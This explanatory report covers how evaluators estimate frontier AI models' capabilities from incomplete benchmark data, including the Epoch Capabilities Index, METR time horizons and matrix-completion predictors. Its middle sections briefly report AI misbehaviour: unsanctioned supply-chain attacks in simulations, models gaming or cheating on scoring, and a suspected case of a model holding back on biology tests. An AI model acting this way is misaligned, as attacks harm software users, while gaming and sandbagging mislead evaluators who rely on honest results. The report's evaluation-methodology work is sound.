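# Estimating the capabilities of the newest AI models from incomplete evaluations

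## Why the newest models have the least data

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities at release are at or near the highest anyone has measured. Developers, government institutes and independent groups test these models to learn what they can do, from fixing software to breaking into computer networks. Companies use the results to choose products, and developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. But testing takes time, and good tests become less useful as they age. The models people most want to measure therefore tend to have the fewest usable results, so anyone who wants to know how capable they are has to estimate it from incomplete results.

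### Benchmarks, indices and time horizons

Evaluators usually compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) tracked scores on one benchmark, MMLU, a set of questions on subjects from history to genetics. In 2020 the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, where random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it can no longer rank them, though it can still distinguish weak models from strong ones.

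Scores on different benchmarks also lack a common scale, so it isn't clear from the scores alone whether 45% on one is better than 90% on another. A capability index addresses this by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it calculates by fitting one statistical model to all the scores it has collected. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

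METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures difficulty in human time instead. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. A complete set of benchmark results would not settle that dispute.

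All these figures are subject to error. A confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee noted. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but the estimate was too imprecise to show how much better.

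### GPT-6 Astra, from launch to METR's result

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The score table in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has forty rows, all with an entry for Astra but only 17 with one for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's competing model. Some of the blanks are on OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI also left Fable out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because it refused most of the questions. OpenAI tested its own models and reported their best scores at any effort setting, regardless of how much reasoning they required. The same day, the programmer Willison (2026) called the benchmarks "self-reported" in *GPT‑6 Astra* and added that he had not yet tried the model.

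One outside result was available on day one. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The foundation's post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because the foundation ran the model in two harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test). OpenAI's table includes only the higher score. The post's text has no date, but *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported both scores on 3 September.

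More results came within a week. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real, current software. The success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by another group, estimates that the longest tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) are between 8 minutes and 1 hour long. The range is wide because Astra had nearly saturated the task set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median prediction had been that such time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

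Early rankings also changed quickly. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, published by the news site OODA Loop, reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis first judged Astra to perform much like GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits OpenAI's launch table, where Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Sol scored 60.9, which put Astra fourth among the six models listed. Six days later, on 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra at 53, tied for first with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. Astra itself had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had revised its index, which lowered all three models' scores, Astra's by the least.

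Later in the month, Epoch AI added Astra to the ECI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in a 28 September post that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is mainly evidence about what the model does unasked, and only indirectly about how capable it is. METR published its figure in its 20 November update.

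| Date (2026) | Days after launch | Who | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 0 | OpenAI | Forty rows of scores, with OpenAI running its own models |
| 3 September | 0 | ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% and 99.9%, in two harnesses |
| By 6 September | 3 at most | Irregular | Cyber tests: 63% on easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 9 September | 6 | Artificial Analysis | Revised Intelligence Index: 53, tied for first |
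| By 10 September | 7 at most | *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* | Horizon without written reasoning: 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| September | 27 at most | Epoch AI | A place on the ECI |
| 28 September | 25 | AISI | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
| 20 November | 78 | METR | Time-horizon result |

### The pace of release

Seventy-eight days is a long wait for METR, though Gemini 3 Pro took almost as long, at 77 days. According to METR's update log and the release dates that Epoch AI lists, METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release and Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days. GPT-5.4 took 36 days, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 55 each.

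The testing itself explains only part of this. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, to choose a suitable harness and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task of a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. In theory that takes a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers then have to check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task. METR estimates that the whole process takes one to two weeks or more. A one-day wait therefore suggests that METR had the model before the public did, while an eleven-week wait is probably due more to access and staff time than to the runs. METR says that its capacity is limited and that it may skip releases. In August 2026 it still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April.

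The lead on the ECI changes often. GPT-4 held it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's analysis, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, or 49 days. Epoch AI announced the finding in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July, so the count runs to about the end of June. For four of the seven models whose waits appear above, including Astra, METR's figure took longer than 49 days to arrive.

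Some of the 17 changes may well be noise, though, because the count relies on the best estimate for each model, and the best estimates at the top are very close. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 (with an interval of about 158 to 170) and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 (about 158 to 169). The intervals also tend to be wider for newer models. They span about 6 points for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 9 for GPT-5 and 12 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Newness doesn't fully explain the width, since GLM-4.6, a Chinese model from September 2025, has an interval of 15 points. Evaluators still have to start again with each release, whether or not it is really an advance.

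The releases since October show the same unevenness. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google has released Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra has the fullest outside record of these, but the results conflict. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new model's documentation in his newsletter thezvi, collected them. AISI placed the model at the frontier on cyber tasks, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress, the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the biology tests as tests and held back, but nobody has demonstrated this. He also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on the ECI.

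There is less data on Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis found a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon on its index, at about 17% lower cost per task. In his Thanksgiving issue of thezvi, Mowshowitz relied mostly on users' impressions. One user said Neon had solved problems that no other model could, including Fable 5.2. Both findings could be accurate, but they are hard to combine into one estimate. By the time that issue came out, Artificial Analysis had already marked GPT-6 Astra as deprecated on its page *GPT-6 Astra* and recommended GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

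### Four kinds of thin data

Data on a model can be too limited because nobody has published a score, the test has no tasks hard enough, the score depends on how the evaluator ran the test, or outsiders cannot access the model. Each problem needs a different remedy. For instance, adding a score from another saturated benchmark fills a blank in a table but doesn't establish how strong the model is.

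OpenAI's launch table has 23 blanks for Fable 5.1. The simplest way to fill the blanks for public benchmarks is to run the tests. Until someone does, a statistician can predict a missing score from the existing ones, since a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on similar ones. These predictions can be biased if the existing scores were reported selectively. Epoch AI accepts that developers may report the tests that favor their models, so it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. Refusals are harder to deal with, because if a model declines most of the questions, rerunning the test won't measure its knowledge.

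When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score is almost useless as an upper limit on its capability. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score supports only a lower bound, a value the true capability reaches or exceeds. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive when they need a human comparison. Lee calculated that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find a programmer available to do it. Cyber tests are easier to renew. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 flaws from the previous three months, mainly because it worried that exposure to older flaws had affected the scores. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, so a better model could still score much higher.

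Scores on that same new test also depend heavily on the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns, and OpenAI reports 11.5% at similar settings when the model ran into fewer limits. Astra's lead over Sol is therefore sevenfold or about threefold, depending on which Sol score is used. AISI has found that raising the cap on computing power changes the measured capability of AI agents and even how fast the frontier appears to move. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so graders have to decide what counts as a success. Even where there are plenty of scores, adding more will not help if each comes from a different set-up. Evaluators need to record the conditions, compare scores obtained under similar ones, and where possible run the same model under several.

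No statistical method can make up for a lack of access. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, but the released version refuses to write working attacks, so ordinary customers cannot check the score. Outsiders have even less access to models that a company keeps for internal use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), Mowshowitz discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic that covered such models. He writes that one could still argue from the public models alone that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump, but that the internal models make this argument untenable. METR could see the internal models only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic redacted parts of the findings before publication. The remedy is an agreement that gives outside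 evaluators access to the model and the freedom to publish, because outsiders otherwise have only the developer's own numbers to judge.

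## Estimating overall capability from a few benchmark scores

Comparing models by their average scores is misleading when they were tested on different benchmarks. A weak model with scores only on easy benchmarks would have a higher average than a strong one with scores only on hard benchmarks. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. The idea comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

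### Fitting the curve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each model has one number, its capability C, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they give the score to expect:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve flattens near 0% for models far below that difficulty and near 100% for models far above it, where the benchmark is saturated.

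The slope determines how wide the useful middle part is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the ECI should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for telling apart two models near 145, while WeirdML stays useful over a much wider range of capability.

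Evaluators see only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues used least squares, in which a program starts from rough values and adjusts them together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They also added a penalty that grows with the size of the estimated values. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every benchmark it took would have no finite capability estimate, since a higher C would always fit slightly better.

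The curve depends only on α(C − D), so the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to fix two values by convention. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and that of GPT-5 to 150.

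In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the curve but kept the curve itself. One reason was to get "better-justified uncertainty estimates", according to Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry*, which lists the 4 November report on the change. The new Bayesian method starts with wide ranges of possible capabilities and difficulties, then uses the scores to narrow each one to a probability distribution. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution.

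The data are sparse relative to the number of unknowns. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty, and the average model had between seven and eight scores. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and by early September 2026 Epoch AI listed values for more than 220 models.

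### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Most pairs of models in such a sparse table have few tests in common, and some have none. The fit can still compare them, because other models' scores link the tests. For instance, in one of Epoch AI's tables, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scores 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. Since the same model produced both scores, the gap is evidence that FrontierMath is harder.

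Suppose model A has taken only benchmark X and scored 73%, while model B has taken only benchmark Y and scored 50%. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, so a score of 73% means a model's capability is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 50% means the two are equal, and 27% means the capability is 10 points below. A third model, M, takes both benchmarks and scores 50% on X and 27% on Y. M's capability therefore equals X's difficulty and is 10 points below Y's, so Y is 10 points harder than X. Model A's capability is 10 points above X's difficulty. Model B's capability equals Y's difficulty, which is also 10 points above X's, so A and B are equally capable.

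Longer chains work the same way, with a fourth model connecting Y to another benchmark Z, and so on. This lets the index put a model from 2023, with scores on tests that today's models would ace, on the same scale as a model from 2026. The actual calculation fits all the scores at once rather than following a single chain, so hundreds of overlapping chains affect each estimate.

Each link adds error. If M happened to be unusually good at the kind of problem in Y, the method would underestimate both Y's difficulty and B's capability. With many models linking X and Y, these errors largely cancel out. The links are weakest at the top of the scale, where few models have done well on the hardest tests. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because nearly all the scores on those benchmarks lay on the flat bottom of the curve,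 where a hard test and an extremely hard one produce similar scores. A new leading model's capability estimate depends on these difficulty estimates, so if later results show that a test was easier than estimated, the rating of a model that did well on it should fall too.

### How much information one score carries

The curve also shows how precisely a single score can locate a model. At an expected score of p, the curve rises by αp(1 − p) for each extra point of capability. If the score has noise of size s, dividing the noise by that rate gives the rough error in the model's capability:

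error in C ≈ s / (αp(1 − p))

For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and noise of 0.05, scores typically land about 5 percentage points from the curve. At an expected score of 50%, the curve rises by 2.5 percentage points per capability point, so the error in estimated capability is 2 points. At 95%, the curve rises by less than 0.5 percentage points per capability point, so the error is about 10.5 points, more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

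This treats the noise as equally large at every score, which overstates it near the ceiling, where scores have little room to vary. Epoch AI now assumes that the noise shrinks towards both ends of the scale, in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). With the same noise at the midpoint, the error at 95% is about 4.6 points.

| Expected score | Error in C, constant noise | Error in C, noise that shrinks near 0% and 100% |
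|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 5.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 95% | 10.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 99% | 50.5 points | 10.1 points |

Under either assumption, the error at 95% is more than double the error at 50%. The formula also treats the curve as a straight line, so it doesn't show how lopsided the error becomes. With constant noise, a score of 95% could easily have been 90% or 100%. A score of 90% corresponds to a capability 7.5 points lower, but no finite capability corresponds to 100%, so a nearly perfect score supports only a lower bound on capability.

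The assumption of 5 percentage points of noise is also optimistic. Repeating a test reduces random error, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on some benchmarks. In one case the 16 runs gave a mean of 0.55, give or take 0.03, but other testers reported different scores, which Epoch AI attributed to different test settings. Repetition doesn't remove differences caused by settings, or those that arise because a model is better at one subject than at others. When Ho and colleagues checked their fit against the actual scores, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. Noise of that size would double every error in the table.

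Several scores give a better estimate of a model's capability than one, provided the tests are of suitable difficulty for it. Suppose a model has four scores near 50%, each with an independent error of 2 points. Combining them reduces the error to about 1 point. A fifth score near 50% would reduce it to 0.89, but a fifth score of 95% would reduce it only to 0.98, even though scores near 100% are less noisy. A new leading model usually adds scores of the second kind, because most established benchmarks are already easy for it.

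### Uncertainty and revisions

Epoch AI takes this into account when deciding which models to rate. Its original rule required scores on at least four benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that relaxing this rule left most estimates similar but produced more outliers. The current rule is stricter and requires at least four informative scores, meaning scores between 10% and 90% after an adjustment that puts all benchmarks on a common range. Once a model qualifies, its other scores count as well. A new model with a dozen near-perfect scores and three informative ones gets no ECI until it has a fourth informative score.

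For the models that qualify, Epoch AI publishes a 90% credible interval. If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside it. Ho and colleagues drew the original paper's error bars by shifting one model's capability until the overall fit became 5% worse. Those bars show how sensitive the fit is to that change, but not how likely the true value is to lie inside them. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values by definition, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

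The Bayesian fit also makes it easier to compare two models. It draws thousands of plausible sets of values, each with a capability for every model, so one can count how often the first model's capability is higher than the second's. Checking whether their intervals overlap is a cruder test because it ignores errors that affect both models. If both ratings depend on the same hard benchmark, an error in its estimated difficulty moves them in the same direction and may barely change the gap between them.

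In Epoch AI's table from early September 2026, before the change of method, the leaders were still too close to separate. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, each with a 90% interval about 6 points wide. Some intervals were far from symmetrical. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with an interval that ran from 3 points below that to 14 points above.

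The scores also change between updates. An earlier Epoch AI table had GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0, and the later update put Fable 5 ahead. Both scores shifted little compared with the uncertainty. The upper limit for GPT-5.5 Pro moved more, falling from about 170 to about 165. New data may explain part of this, but Epoch AI probably also calculated the intervals differently, since GPT-5 had an interval of 9 points in the earlier table and none in the later one.

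The list that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 allows a comparison over a longer period. Converted to the ECI's scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as the fixed points, it puts OpenAI's o3 at 146.7, GPT-4 at 125.0 and Claude Opus 4 at 140.7. By September 2026, their scores were 147.1, 126.2 and 143.0. The conversion is rough because the older list gives models at particular effort settings, but a shift of 1 or 2 points seems normal even for models that had been out for months.

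Epoch AI explains that a model's value can change without any new result for that model, because every new score in the table changes the joint fit. Selective reporting by developers could cause a more systematic shift, with early values too high and later ones lower. Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing capability estimates from recent benchmarks on which major developers had published scores with estimates from recent benchmarks on which they had not. The first set gave values 0.12 higher in the study's units, or nearly 3 ECI points. However, random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large, so the difference may be due to chance. The test was too weak to rule out a 3-point bias, which would matter a great deal among today's leading models.

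Epidemiologists use a method called nowcasting, or predicting the present, to estimate the final values of figures that change after publication. During an outbreak, the first count of yesterday's cases is too low because some laboratories have yet to report. To correct it, epidemiologists look at earlier days and work out what share of the final count had usually arrived by the same stage. If the usual share is 60% and 300 cases have been reported so far, they estimate that the final count will be 500. They use the variation in past shares to judge how far off the estimate could be.

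The same could work for capability scores. Someone would record each model's ECI one week, one month and six months after it first appeared, and compare these values with the one it eventually settled at. The average revision would give a correction for new models. The spread of the revisions would give an empirical error range, which would also be a good check on the published intervals.

Epoch AI's published method includes no such correction. It uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about how a model's capability relates to its release date. Nowcasting would also be harder here than in an epidemic. Late reports nearly always raise a case count, but late scores can move an index value either way. The switch to a Bayesian fit in November 2026 also mixes the effects of changes in method with those of changes in the data. Rerunning the current method on dated copies of the old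 score table would separate the two. Epoch AI's code is public, so the main obstacle is getting those copies.

### What a single number leaves out

These estimates assume that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that it can't, and that they used one for simplicity. The case for using one number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models, the median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

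A correlation of 0.68 leaves room for real differences, which appear where the curve's predictions are wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, several Claude models scored higher than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, they scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies had different priorities. When a new model has only a few scores, the choice of benchmarks can shift its ECI. If four of a Claude model's first five scores come from coding benchmarks, its ECI will probably start too high.

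Epoch AI partly addresses this problem with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, each on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. These indices require only two benchmarks in the subject, so they are available sooner but are less certain.

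A more thorough approach is to estimate several skills at once. The case for this is strongest when the comparison includes people. Most people do almost perfectly on the puzzles in ARC-AGI and barely beat guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can produce both rankings. A four-axis Bayesian version of the index, from the summer of 2026, gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability. The curve converts the weighted sum into an expected score. Because the weighted abilities are added together, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

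But this needs far more data than anyone has. Only about 6% of the version's score table is filled, partly because it treats each effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the method must estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of skills that explained the scores about equally well.

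The paper therefore adds two assumptions about order. The first is a strict rule for the human groups. On every skill, an expert in a field must be at least as good as a skilled generalist, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The second, which the data can overrule, is that each release in an AI model family such as Claude Opus should improve on the last, by more if more time has passed. The human rule alone left two competing solutions. With both assumptions, every run found the same four skills, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Four of the ten runs still put the human groups and 18 older or smaller models in different places on the practical-task axis.

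The four-axis version predicts held-out scores clearly better than a single number does, so the extra skills are probably real. It is less helpful for a new model with few scores, because the model's estimated abilities then come partly from the assumption that it improves on its predecessor, and so aren't independent evidence that it did. This problem is worst for the older question-answering axis. No frontier model has taken the benchmarks that define that axis most clearly, so the frontier models' positions on it come from the assumptions. Epoch AI's single number is cruder, but it doesn't assume progress. With five or six scores, it is probably safer to use the single number and then look at which benchmarks the model did unusually well or badly on.

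### Whether an ECI point is a real unit

Another objection is that, even if capability does lie on one scale, the step from 120 to 130 ECI points may not be the same amount of progress as the step from 150 to 160. The numbers 130 and 150 are arbitrary, but that is harmless, since the calendar's starting point is arbitrary too and the 1950s were still as long as the 1990s.

The scores by themselves mostly put models in order. The distances between models come from the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes. On any one benchmark, the curve makes the step from 50% to 73% worth as many points as the step from 73% to 88%, though nothing in the data requires this. A curve of a different shape would stretch some distances and shrink others, and if each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine little more than the order.

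Designers also write new benchmarks for tasks that current models can almost do, so a change in what they choose to test can look like a change in the pace of progress. Even a perfect unit of benchmark performance would not measure general capability, since a small gain in test scores might make a large difference to what a model can do at work, or no difference at all.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, at least in theory, so a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

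A test from the original paper could answer part of the objection. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted the scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, so the results evidently don't depend on the exact curve. But the test also supports the critics, because if two curves fit equally well, the data can't show which one has the right spacing.

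A better reply from Epoch AI is that a point already has a definite meaning in terms of scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, 10 extra points multiply the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. Points also correlate with METR's time horizon, a measure from outside the index. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. That relationship could change as new models arrive, and time horizons have their own problems, but it ties the scale to something people can picture.

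These replies justify using the ECI to rank models and predict their scores. The claim about equally impressive jumps is much weaker. Whether one release was twice as big a leap as another depends on a curve that Epoch AI chose for convenience. It is safer to say that a model with an ECI of 160 should score about 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, because anyone can run the benchmark and check.

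## Predicting the test results a new model does not yet have

The ECI's curve can also predict a new model's scores on benchmarks it has not taken, but it gives identical predictions for two models with the same ECI, even if one is stronger at coding and the other at math. Matrix completion is more flexible. It starts from a mostly empty table (a matrix) of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It then fits a few hidden numbers per model and per benchmark to reproduce the known scores, and uses those numbers to predict every empty cell.

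### How matrix completion fills a cell

Suppose three models have taken three benchmarks, except that nobody has run model C on benchmark Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Model C | 40 | 30 | ? |

One method assigns each model a strength and each benchmark an easiness, then multiplies the two to predict the score. Strengths of 2, 1.5 and 1 for the models and easiness values of 40, 30 and 20 for the benchmarks reproduce all eight known scores. The missing score should then be 1 × 20 = 20.

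Real scores never fit this neatly, so a program looks for the values that minimize the squared errors, much as the original ECI fit does. It can also give each model and benchmark a second hidden number for how much it leans towards some subject. If Z is a coding test with a second number of 2, and model C has a coding lean of 5, the prediction for the empty cell rises by 2 × 5 = 10 points, to 30. However, C's two known scores fit the one-number pattern perfectly, so someone would have to run C on another coding benchmark to detect the lean. New models often have this problem because they have few scores, and a method with more hidden numbers needs more scores from each model.

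### What a handful of scores can predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the idea to frontier models. By May 2026 they had collected 4,493 public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the model-by-benchmark table. They merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the smaller table.

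The paper tested different numbers of hidden factors by withholding some of the scores and trying to recover them. Two factors gave the smallest error. The first is general capability, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates long-context and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics. It has little to do with overall capability, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5 on it. The paper also reports that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. But those parts are small (for example, 11 models on 7 benchmarks or 6 models on 13), so the test on withheld scores is better evidence for two factors.

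Their predictor, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. BenchPress then adds together an overall level, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark and a correction from the two hidden factors, and converts the sum back to a percentage. With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.63 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the error was 4.43 points.

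A median error of 4.6 points is tolerable for many purposes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that a different harness can move a score by more than 5 points. But half of the errors are larger than 4.6 points, and some are much larger. Predictions are also least helpful for choosing between the leading models. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, but only 83.8% of the time across all pairs. It identified only 72.4% of the models that belonged in the top tenth of a typical benchmark.

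Prediction errors are smaller when the model already has many scores and resembles another model in the table, and when the benchmark has scores for many models. A second program used such signals, along with the disagreement between several prediction methods, to rank the predictions by their risk of error. The least risky fifth had a median error of 1.83 points. An evaluator could accept those predictions and spend the testing budget on the rest.

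The authors also asked which benchmarks to run first. They added one benchmark at a time, always the one that most reduced the error over the whole table. The first five were:

- GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions
- the Codeforces rating, from competitive programming
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC-AGI puzzles

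The median error with those five was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaces Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1 with a code-editing test and two sets of mathematics problems, had an error of 4.55. Among all 53,130 ways to choose five of the 25 cheap benchmarks, the lowest error was 4.47, so choosing them step by step lost very little accuracy.

The error of 3.93 is somewhat optimistic, though, because the authors chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. They advise choosing the benchmarks again whenever the table changes.

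GPT-5.5 was also asked to predict the missing scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, better than BenchPress, but 4.70 without them. The names probably helped because GPT-5.5's training data included published results, which it can't include for a model released after that training.

### A pretrained model and stored answers

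In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) presented MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on over a million artificial tables. It fills in the missing entries of a new table in one pass, without further training. They tested it on an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, holding out about a tenth of the models at a time and revealing scores on up to 15 benchmarks for each held-out model.

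MatrixFormer's error was 0.907 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical model lies from the benchmark's average. A simpler method based on correlations between benchmarks had an error of 1.179, about as bad as guessing the average. On a second sparse table, MatrixFormer's error was 0.608 and the simpler method's was 0.717. MatrixFormer had no advantage where the table was nearly full. On a complete table of 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the simpler method's error was slightly lower, at 0.271 compared with 0.290 for MatrixFormer.

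These errors aren't comparable with BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points. The units differ, and the root mean square error that Saha and colleagues report gives extra weight to large misses, which a median mostly ignores. They also didn't include BenchPress's predictor in their comparison, so it isn't clear which is better. An error of 0.9 standard deviations is still large for ranking a new model against other models.

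A benchmark score also discards a lot of information, since two models can both score 60% while failing quite different questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the stored answers themselves. Its method converts every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar two models' answers are, giving most weight to answers to similar questions, so the models need not have answered the same ones. The method places models with similar answers close together on a map and predicts a model's missing score from its position and the other models' scores.

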